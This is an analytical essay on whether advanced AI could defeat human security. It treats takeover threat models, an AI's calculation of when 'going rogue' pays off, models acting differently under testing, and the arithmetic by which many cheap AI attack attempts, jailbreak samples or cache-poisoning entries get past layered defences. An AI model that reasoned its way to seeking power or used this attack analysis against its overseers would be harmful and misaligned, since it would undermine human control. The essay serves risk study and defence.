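# Could advanced AI defeat human security?

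## What the question asks

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement of a version of this worry, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument behind it requires both that AI systems could overcome whatever people did to stop them and that they would try. People therefore often divide the argument into questions of capability ("could they?") and motive ("would they?").

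The capability half is about human security in a broad sense, meaning all the digital, institutional, physical and military defences that people maintain against hostile action. (The United Nations uses the same phrase for a different idea.) Surveys of the argument divide it slightly differently. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists capable systems, misaligned goals, power-seeking and the resulting disempowerment as separate steps, and reviews the evidence only for misalignment and power-seeking. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, puts "Would misaligned AI actually succeed?" under its own heading, on the grounds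 that intelligence is not the same as power.

The main reason to separate capability from motive is that they call for different evidence. To find out whether a model can break into a network, a tester builds one, tells the model to break in and watches what happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls tests for dangerous knowledge or skills "harmful capability evaluations". A test like this shows very little about whether the model would break in unasked. For that, researchers study propensities, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as how often and why AI systems use their capabilities to undermine control. In practice, tests do not fully separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a poor score could reflect how a model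 behaves under test as well as what it can do.

Official definitions sometimes mix what an AI system can do with what it tends to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-replication, a capability, alongside power-seeking behaviour, a tendency.

### Assuming the motive

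In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts off the question of how AI systems might become hostile and asks what would happen if they did. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and that these systems have roughly human abilities in research and planning. He argues that they could defeat the combined forces of the entire world. By defeat he means that people are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", with no way of recovering control. He does not count subtle manipulation of the public.

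He describes two ways advanced AI could defeat human security. One requires superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The other requires only AIs of about human ability, if there are enough of them (he imagines hundreds of millions to start with).

The premise is useful because it keeps a discussion of capability from turning into an argument over whether machines can want things, but it assumes a lot. One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overpower everybody. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs are willing to coordinate against people, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This follows only because the premise already puts the AIs on one side. Coordination depends partly on capability, since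 the systems need a way to communicate, and partly on motive, since they need a reason to side with one another over the people they work for.

In his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus thinks some AIs might side with humanity. Billions of competent AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some of them might help prevent any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity would not know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on its side. Their answer is about the agents' motives, while the surrounding argument is about capability.

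### Whether a yes is already reason to worry

Karnofsky argues that anyone who accepts that AI could defeat humanity should already be worried, even before analysing how an AI might come to have goals of its own. Very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and if people are about to build one, he would put the burden of proof on whoever thinks it is safe.

Even if an advanced AI could defeat human security, it would not follow that it probably will, because an AI with no motive to do so may never try. Most adults could poison a relative's dinner, but almost none do. In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that societies limit crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and also by teaching children that it is wrong.

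Defenders can also use AI. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the finder means to exploit it or repair it, and a company can turn an AI on its own systems before an attacker does. Carlsmith expects that earlier generations of AI will already have improved cybersecurity and stress-tested the monitoring by the time the first superintelligence arrives. Whether AI could defeat human security depends on both sides, so evidence that AI has become better at attack settles little unless we also know how defenses have changed.

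Still, Karnofsky claims only that a yes is reason to worry, and he seems right about that. A confident no would almost by itself rule out the most extreme version of the danger, because people could contain the AI systems that turned out badly and learn from them. If AI systems could defeat human security, a great deal would depend on giving them the right motives, but whether they would try to defeat it would still need a separate argument.

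### Capability in Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each premise of his argument, assuming all the earlier ones hold. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (he lists scientific research, strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

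| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Capability or motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Human motives |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | AI motives, and human skill in shaping them |
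| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Both |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Mostly capability, some motive |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | Neither: a judgement of value |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he warns against relying on any of these figures, because low and high settings for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. The calculation also depends on the probabilities being conditional. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for examining them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities would be valid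 only if the premises were independent.

Premises 4 and 5 each mix motive with ability. Premise 4 already requires some success, because a system that sought power but was bad at getting it would not cause a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 5 is the closest in the chain to "could they?". Carlsmith goes no higher than 40% on it because a trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and because people would respond. They might recall products, pass laws, sign treaties or ban whole classes of system. But the answer also depends on how many AIs are seeking power at the time and whether they keep at it, which is a matter of motive.

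In his 2021 figures, raising premise 5 to certainty while leaving the others unchanged increases the total probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 13%. Raising premise 1 to certainty as well brings it to about 20%. Certainty about capability therefore roughly quadruples the risk but still leaves catastrophe less likely than not. This calculation is crude, since anyone who became sure of those two premises would probably revise the others. Still, a one-in-five chance is high enough to worry about, so the modest form of Karnofsky's claim holds.

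Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The last premise covers both whether deployed systems would seek power and whether they would succeed. Two people could therefore agree on 20% even if one thought AI was unlikely to seek power and the other thought it was likely to seek power but unlikely to succeed.

### How capability feeds motive

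The two halves also affect each other. In his 2025 essay Carlsmith treats an AI's decision to "go rogue", that is, to seek power in ways its makers did not intend, as a choice between its best rogue option and its best alternative. The AI's chance of success is one of the things it weighs. Let *q* be that chance, *S* the value to the AI of succeeding, *F* the value of failing and *N* the value of behaving well. In the simplest case, going rogue is the better option when

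*qS* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *N*, which means *q* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

As an invented example, if an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and behaving well at 60, it needs a better than 60% chance of success to prefer an attempt to behaving well. If its makers can make failure worse for it, at −100, it needs a better than 80% chance. Reluctance about particular steps, such as hurting people, would raise the required chance further.

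Stronger defences therefore make an attempt less likely to work and, for an AI that reasons like this, less likely to happen. Weaker defences have the opposite effects. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument imagines an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", able to take over easily and by many routes. Such an AI has little to fear from failure and can choose the route it objects to least, so even a weak preference for power might be enough to motivate an attempt. Researchers can still study capability with motive held fixed, as Karnofsky does, but it would be a mistake to then multiply estimates of the two as though they were independent.

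### Computers, power and survival

The question also needs a definition of success. "Defeating human security" could mean breaking into computers, disempowering humanity or killing everyone, and some of these are far harder than others.

Breaking into computers is the easiest of them, and it has its own vocabulary. Suppose the electronic lock on a flat's front door springs open when someone holds a magnet against one corner. The flaw is a *vulnerability* because it lets someone do what the owner meant to forbid. A working method of using it, here holding the right magnet in the right place, is an *exploit*. The flaw is a *zero-day* until the lock's maker learns of it and fixes it. The fix is a *patch*, and it protects only the doors whose owners install it.

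The attacker at the door could also be an *agent*, an AI model that runs with tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If told to open the lock, it might find the manual, try a magnet on one corner, note the result and try the next. *Copies* are running instances of the same model. A thousand copies can work on a thousand doors at once, and a small chance at each door can add up to a good chance of getting through at least one. Copies also share gaps in knowledge, so all thousand may miss the flaw if the model lacks the information that magnets matter.

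Breaking through human security would not by itself give an AI control over people. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Defeat in Karnofsky's sense is the violent way to disempower humanity, but there are quieter ones. Bales and colleagues note that people might voluntarily hand over power because AI systems are useful, for example by letting them control military drones. Carlsmith adds that a power-seeking system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. In such cases, an AI might end up in charge without having beaten much human security.

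Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control", which is broader than disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition from this year's international safety report. The definition covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the impossible cases amount to disempowerment, and the same paper notes that even those need not end in extinction.

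Today's systems apparently fall short of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) agrees and lists what is missing: much better long-term planning, concealment, evasion of oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown. Both rely on February's international report, so they count as one assessment. A separate review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scored the available studies and found the case for loss of control weakly plausible. It attributes this result to the immature science of testing and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. Karnofsky and Carlsmith are writing about future systems, so the limits of this year's models do not answer their arguments.

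Extinction, the death of every human being, would be much harder to cause, because a few surviving communities anywhere would be enough to prevent it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long record in national security, discusses this question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found AI-caused extinction possible but extremely difficult, and pandemics a more serious route to it than nuclear war or climate change.

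A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the RAND report, objects that the difficulty of killing everyone depends on the starting point. Whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as past genocides show, and an AI in permanent control would have no deadline. This seems right about what such an AI could do. If so, the obstacles RAND describes apply mainly to an AI that tries to kill everyone while people still govern themselves, and much less to one that has already disempowered them.

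## Why many unlikely attempts can add up to near certainty

One AI agent attacking a well-defended target will usually fail. But copies of a model are cheap to run, and if one success is enough, an attacker with thousands of copies can succeed even when nearly all of them fail. Part of the case that AI could defeat human security rests on this arithmetic, which holds under certain conditions.

Call one try by one agent at one target an *attempt*, and let *p* be its chance of success. A *campaign* is a set of *n* attempts towards the same end. The easiest way to find the chance that a campaign succeeds is to start with the chance that it fails completely. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the result of one attempt has no bearing on any other, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case at least one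 attempt succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. A campaign of 100 attempts then succeeds about 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 attempts the figure is 63%, with 3,000 it is 95%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. (A thousand attempts bring one success on average, but some campaigns have two or three successes and 37% have none.)

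When *p* is small, the chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends only on the product *np*. If *np* is 3, that chance is about 5%, which means that 3/*p* attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A defender who faces ten times as many attempts must therefore make each one ten times less likely to work to keep the overall risk the same. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) makes the same point without the numbers.

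Thousands of attempts can be inexpensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), attempts limited to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $10 each on average. At that price, an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt could make 3,000 attempts for about $30,000 and have a 95% chance of at least one success.

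*LaCache* (2026) applies the formula to an attack on a semantic cache, which stores a chatbot service's earlier answers and reuses them when a new question is similar enough. The attacker plants bad entries, hoping the service will give one to another user. For one version of the attack, a single entry got past the checks about 0.5% of the time in simulation, and a batch of 50 had at least one success 19% of the time, almost exactly as the formula predicts. A 50% chance of at least one success would take about 164 entries. The close match is weak evidence about real attacks, because the simulation made the attempts independent by drawing entries at random from a pool, and real attempts may not be independent.

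The formula gives the right answer only if all of the following hold:

- *p* is above zero.
- The attempts are independent.
- *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next.
- A failed attempt costs the attacker nothing.
- One success is enough.

None of these can safely be assumed. Some can fail without much effect on the overall chance of success, while the failure of others would make success unlikely instead of nearly certain.

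### Targets that no number of attempts will break

A lock with no flaw stays shut however many people try it. Let *q* be the probability that a given attacker can break the target at all, and let *p* be its chance per attempt if it can. The chance of at least one success is then

*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ],

which never rises above *q*. If *q* is 30% and *p* is 0.001, then 1,000 attempts give 19% and 10,000 give 30%. A million more attempts add essentially nothing.

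*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports ceilings of this sort in language models given up to 10,000 tries at the same problem. The models are now old, but the results still help show how repetition works. The small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training had included too little code. A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, solved all but one of 128 school arithmetic problems, and more tries could not have helped with that one because its answer key was wrong.

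For a language model, *p* is rarely zero. Brown and colleagues note that if a model gives every possible text some probability, it will eventually produce any answer, given unlimited tries. But a chance of one in 10³⁰ is useless to any attacker. An attacker is likely to succeed if *p* is large compared with one over the number of attempts they can make.

It is hard to tell by testing whether *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero or just very small. If all *n* attempts fail, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Showing that *p* is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and testers rarely make that many attempts. In the cyber results in McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), each model had five attempts per task, and five failures rule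 out only values of *p* above about 45%. A score of zero on such a test is compatible with a target that the model could never break and with one that it would almost certainly break in 10,000 attempts.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share gaps in knowledge, so they tend to miss the same flaws. Because of this *correlated failure*, a thousand attempts by copies raise the chance of success much less than a thousand independent attempts would.

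To see how much less, suppose that nobody knows *p* for a certain target, but that *p* is the same for all the copies. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, and its mean is the first divided by their sum, so Beta(0.1, 99.9) has a mean of 0.001, the same as before. But it is very lopsided: there is a 50% chance that *p* is below about six in a million, and roughly a one in forty chance that it is above 1%. The rare high values pull up the average.

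For any such distribution *f*(*p*), the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is the formula's result averaged over all the values that *p* might have:

1 − ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ *f*(*p*) d*p*.

A single attempt still succeeds one time in a thousand. The difference shows only with repetition:

| Attempts | Independent, *p* = 0.001 | 30% chance that the target is breakable, then *p* = 0.001 | Shared *p* from Beta(0.1, 99.9) |
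|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19% | 21% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 30% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 30% | 60% |

With independent attempts, 3,000 are enough for a 95% chance. With the shared *p* it takes about 10¹⁵, a million billion.

This is because the attacker would probably have got into an easy target early, so a long run of failures suggests that the target is one of the hard ones. In this example, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from one in 1,000 at the start to one in 11,000 after 1,000 failures, even though the target itself hasn't changed.

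The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, and Beta(0.1, 99.9) is a deliberately harsh choice. Beta(1, 999) also has a mean of 0.001 but puts much less weight near zero. Under it, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 1,000 attempts, 91% after 10,000 and 99.9% after a million. Correlated failure can therefore either delay near certainty or put it out of reach, and the average success rate isn't enough to tell which.

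### What repeated sampling shows

Experiments with language models fit the lopsided picture better than the simple formula. Brown and colleagues gave a model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real bug reports from software projects. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each, beating the 43% fixed by the best single-try system of the time. But if every try had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 20 tries per bug would have fixed 97% of them. Similarly, a small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming problems with one try each and 7.1% with 10,000 tries each, while the simple formula predicts about 86%.

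In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the shortfall. On any one problem, the formula predicts a fast, exponential decline: each extra attempt shrinks the chance of still having no right answer by the same factor. But average success over a whole set of problems had followed a power law. Under a power law, once most problems have been solved, the share still unsolved shrinks by a constant factor only with each tenfold increase in attempts.

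Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual cases, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse.) In each case taken alone, the chance that every attempt would fail declined exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across cases followed a power law because a small fraction of cases had extremely low values of *p*, and these made up nearly all the cases still unsolved after many attempts. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of *p* near zero behaves like *p* to the power *b* − 1. For a Beta distribution, *b* is the first parameter, so with Beta(0.1, 99.9) a tenfold increase in attempts removes only about a fifth of the remaining chance of failure.

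Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was an exception in the jailbreaking data. Every prompt worked on it within the number of tries allowed, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law because there were no very hard cases to slow the decline. The same will happen with any set of targets that are all moderately weak, and the simple formula is a reasonable guide for them.

An attacker must also notice when it has succeeded. Brown and colleagues found that with 10,000 tries per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98.44% of a set of mathematics problems. But the best common method for picking one answer out of the 10,000 chose correctly only 41.41% of the time, barely better than with 100 tries. Success is easier to recognize in attacks on computers, where a crash or a login is usually easy to detect, than in plans that take months to play out. Carlini,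 Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that an automatic checker for memory errors let them separate real flaws from imagined ones, and that all 112 flaws they had reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

### Do different agents fail on the same things?

An obvious remedy for correlated failure is to use different models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) compares many weaker agents to population-based search, in which a varied group of searchers explores more possibilities than one strong searcher on a single path. Recent tests partly support this, but they mostly measure how well agents find or repair vulnerabilities, and breaking into a live system takes more than that.

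Repeated attempts by a single agent soon stop producing new successes if the agent is consistent. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents had four attempts at each of 250 security repair tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 tasks, had mixed results on 44, and never repaired the other 68. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent, with 132 tasks repaired every time and 66 mixed results, but it repaired more tasks at least once. Some inconsistency helps someone who needs only one success, because another attempt might go differently. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that after about five runs, most of its repair agents found little more.

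Adding other companies' models helped more. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each repaired between 193 and 198 of the *CWE-bench* tasks at least once, and together they repaired 226. All three failed on the remaining 24 tasks. If their failures had been independent, we would expect only two or three such tasks.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found the same thing when eight agents looked for vulnerabilities in proposed software changes. The best four each found about 75% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses were independent, three such agents would together find 98%, but the top three found about 90%. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four, and they missed 23. Models from different companies evidently miss some of the same vulnerabilities, perhaps because they learn from much the same text.

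Attackers can also divide the work among copies of a model. Carlini and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, told each copy of their model to focus on a different file of the program under test, because many copies would otherwise report the same bug. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. One of them found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

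Those thousand runs were more like searching a thousand rooms than throwing one die a thousand times. If one of a program's 1,000 files contains a flaw, and a copy of the model always spots it when it checks that file, then 1,000 copies that pick files at random have a 63% chance of finding it. If each copy checks a different file, they are certain to find it. Well-coordinated copies can therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, provided that there is a flaw and the model can recognise it.

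Different models' finds also seem to overlap less when there are more bugs to find. In *SWE-Test* (2026), five models each had 12 hours per program to look for real bugs. Their 18 confirmed finds covered 13 distinct bugs.

### How much effort goes into each attempt

The chance *p* depends on how long an attempt may run, so an attacker with a fixed budget must choose between more attempts and longer ones. AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into from start to finish. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A hundred attempts at 10 million tokens each would have used far more computing than one attempt at 30 million, and quite possibly all of them would have failed.

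AISI's work with the security firm Irregular suggests that longer attempts succeed more often across many cyber tasks. Each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and AISI solved around 8% of its tasks only after raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The work suggests that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker could instead use those 50 million tokens for 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, which is better than the long attempt's 30%. But if the 5% is an average over tasks, and the model can never finish most of them in 2 million tokens, then 25 short attempts might do little better than one.

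McFadyen and colleagues tested this choice on subjects other than hacking by comparing one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget. When models answered questions without tools, the ten short runs did better by 19 percentage points on hard exam questions and 28 points on medical questions. The gains were much smaller on work with tools in a lasting environment, at about 3 points in mathematics and software engineering and 6 points on command-line tasks. Newer models generally gained less than older ones, and the three newest did slightly worse on the mathematics when they split their budget. Hacking is more like the work with tools than like an exam. In separate data on hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. An attacker with one of the newest models would therefore probably gain more from longer attempts than from extra short ones,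 at least until each attempt is long enough to finish the job.

A shared limit also causes correlated failures, because it stops every copy at the same point. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) counted how agents failed over ten tries at each of three collections of hacking puzzles. On one collection, Cybench, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds of interaction roughly halved the average number of failures due to running out of rounds, from 25.5 to 12.6. Failures to answer in the required format rose from 5.8 to 14.7, which offset some of the gain.

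The value of *p* also changes as models improve. In Anthropic's test of its own models, an older model built a working exploit in 2 of 250 trials and its successor built one in 181. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that each trial started from a known crash, that the test left out some of the browser's defences, and that nobody has independently repeated it. If a change of that size carried over to real targets, a campaign that needed hundreds of attempts with one model might need only a handful with the next. An attacker who has reached the ceiling for one model can wait for a better one, but a defender can use that time to repair the flaws.

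### Attacks with several stages

Many attacks work only if several steps all succeed. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who has to reach a machine without alerting the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send commands without alerting the system that monitors for unusual behaviour. A mistake at any step could ruin the attack. There are exceptions, such as the Heartbleed flaw, which by itself let attackers read other people's private information from web servers.

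Suppose an attack has ten stages, each try at a stage has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker makes 1,000 tries at every stage. The attacker then has a 63% chance of getting through any particular stage, but only about a 1% chance of getting through all ten. With 10,000 tries at every stage, those chances rise to more than 99.99% and about 99.95%. Layers of defence that work well against a modest number of attempts can fail quite suddenly against a larger number.

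This depends on the attacker keeping its progress. If a mistake at any stage sends it back to the beginning, a successful attempt has to pass all ten stages in a row, which happens with probability 10⁻³⁰. Even a trillion copies making a trillion attempts each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding once. Real attacks fall between keeping all progress and losing all of it. An attacker can search openly available software for flaws on its own machines as often as it likes without anyone noticing, but once it is inside someone else's network, a mistake may get it thrown out.

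Ceilings and shared blind spots also reduce an attacker's chance of success much more when there are several stages. If the attacker has a 90% chance of being able to break each stage at all, independently of the others, its chance of breaking all ten stages can't exceed 35%, however often it tries. If instead each stage has its own unknown *p* from the Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution, even a million tries per stage give only about a 0.6% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Ten times as many tries restore near certainty only when *p* isn't too small at any stage. A defender who wants to stop a very persistent attacker should therefore prioritize having one or two layers that the attacker can't break at all over adding layers that each fail one time in a thousand.

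### When one success is enough

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models tried each of 507 office tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of them, but its estimated rate of succeeding all 20 times was 18%. The 94% matters more for an attacker that can keep trying, so a model can be too erratic for a company to depend on and still be dangerous.

Lohn agrees that attackers often need only one successful campaign, but he gives some exceptions. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defenders remove it. Sometimes there is a deadline, and defenders win by holding out until a crisis has passed. An attacker who needs several successes can still get them with enough attempts. At *p* = 0.001, it has a 95% chance of getting ten independent successes in about 15,700 attempts, a little over five times as many as it needs for one.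 A deadline can matter more because it caps the number of attempts, *n*. Besides the cost of computing, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make all later attempts less likely to work.

### Some target or this target

The conditions for near certainty are easiest to meet when the attacker doesn't care which target it breaks. Lohn notes that criminals can choose the hospital or school with the worst defences, and that someone who wants only to cause havoc in a town can attack its police station, fire station, power grid and nearby dam all at once. Variety among targets then helps the attacker. If the attacker makes one attempt at each of 1,000 targets, each with its own separate value of *p* from the Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution, the chance of at least one success is back at 63%. With 1,000 attempts at each target, each has a 21% chance of falling, so at least one success is practically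 certain. This would not work if the targets all shared the same strong defence, or if the attacking model lacked a skill it needed for all of them.

The attacker's chances also depend heavily on whether the defenders have already found the same techniques. Lohn imagines an attacking agent that knows 1,000 techniques and a stronger defending agent that has blocked a million. If both drew their techniques at random from a very large pool, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of the attacker's 1,000 would work, even if the defender had blocked 99.9% of the pool. But if the stronger agent finds everything that the weaker one finds, none of the attacker's techniques would work.

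Real models fall between these two cases. In the code review test, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. A defender with the newer model would have blocked all but four of the openings available to an attacker with the older one, though those four might be enough for the attacker to get in. Models from different companies overlap less. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 repair tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Defenders who check their systems with several companies' models should leave fewer openings than those who rely on the best model alone.

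So a persistent AI attacker is almost certain to break into something if there are many varied targets, each attempt takes few resources, and failure carries little penalty. To conclude the same about one particular target, we need evidence that the attacker can succeed against it at all, that *p* isn't tiny compared with one over the number of attempts it can make, and that it can retry each stage without losing its progress. Defeat in Karnofsky's sense would require success against particular targets, such as armed forces and the people able to shut the AIs down, and the formula alone does very little to show whether attacks on them would succeed.

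## Whether there are always more flaws to find

Even an attacker that can make thousands of attempts on a computer system usually needs a vulnerability it can find and use before the owner fixes it. If software contains practically endless vulnerabilities, fixing them one at a time will never keep a persistent attacker out. If the number is limited, defenders could in principle find and fix nearly all of them, and AI might help.

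### Anderson's argument for the attacker

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that even an attacker with modest resources can break into any large and complex system. He supposes that a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can only test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

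If there are a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy finds about one bug a year and Brian finds about 10,000. That is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take 100 million hours a year. The error makes his case look weaker than it is.) After ten years, Brian has about a 10% chance of knowing any particular bug. By then Paddy has found about ten, and the chance that Brian knows them all is less than one in ten billion. To have a 95% chance of knowing one particular bug, Brian would need about 3 billion hours of testing, or 300 years at his current rate.

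Anderson considered what might help Brian. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 people to find one useful bug a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same one is still 1%. A single change might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for data, a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might remove them all. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust also prevent many bugs at once today, but rewriting decades of older code in them would be slow and expensive. Designers could also make the part of a system that security depends on so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make it harder to write applications for their products.

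The argument depends on Paddy and Brian finding different bugs. If bugs turned up in the same order for everyone, Brian would need less than an hour to find the bug that takes Paddy a year. Real searches fall between these two cases, because some bugs are easier to find and everybody tends to find those first.

### Dense or sparse?

Vulnerabilities are *dense* if fixing one leaves an attacker many others that are just as good. They are *sparse* if each fix removes a noticeable share of what an attacker could use. One way to tell which is the case is to measure how often two parties independently find the same flaw.

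*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, studied zero-days that people had found and kept private. On average, 6.9 years passed between discovery and public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or more and another quarter less than 18 months, and that severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year. That is between the 1% and the 10% in the two versions of Anderson's sum. If the rate stayed constant, outsiders would find about a third of the stockpile in 6.9 years.

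These figures suggest that vulnerabilities are dense, but people in the field disputed them. An industry source told Motherboard that the zero-days he had seen lasted about a year on average and never more than three. *Zero Days, Millions in damage*, a review from the security think tank BASIC, criticised the study's data and assumptions. Private stockpiles are hard to sample fairly, so none of these figures is strong evidence on its own.

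Low overlap between the flaws that different people find is also weaker evidence that flaws are dense than it seems, because overlap depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. In Anderson's example, Brian has a 1% chance of finding Paddy's bug in a year, but he would have a 95% chance if he did 300 times as much testing on the same software. RAND measured overlap when skilled people did much of the searching by hand. Overlap could be much higher once AI systems do the searching.

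Even if vulnerabilities are dense, an attacker may not get in if it has to pass several layers of defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, independently. The chance that any of five independent attacks gets through all ten is then about 0.1%. By Lohn's formula, about 25 such defences would keep the chance that low against a million attacks. But the paper also considers an attacker that learns from failure. If each defence stops it once, and it can then always beat that defence, it can get through all 25 in 50 attempts. Layers also help less if one flaw lets an attacker through several of them.

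### When more searching helps the defender

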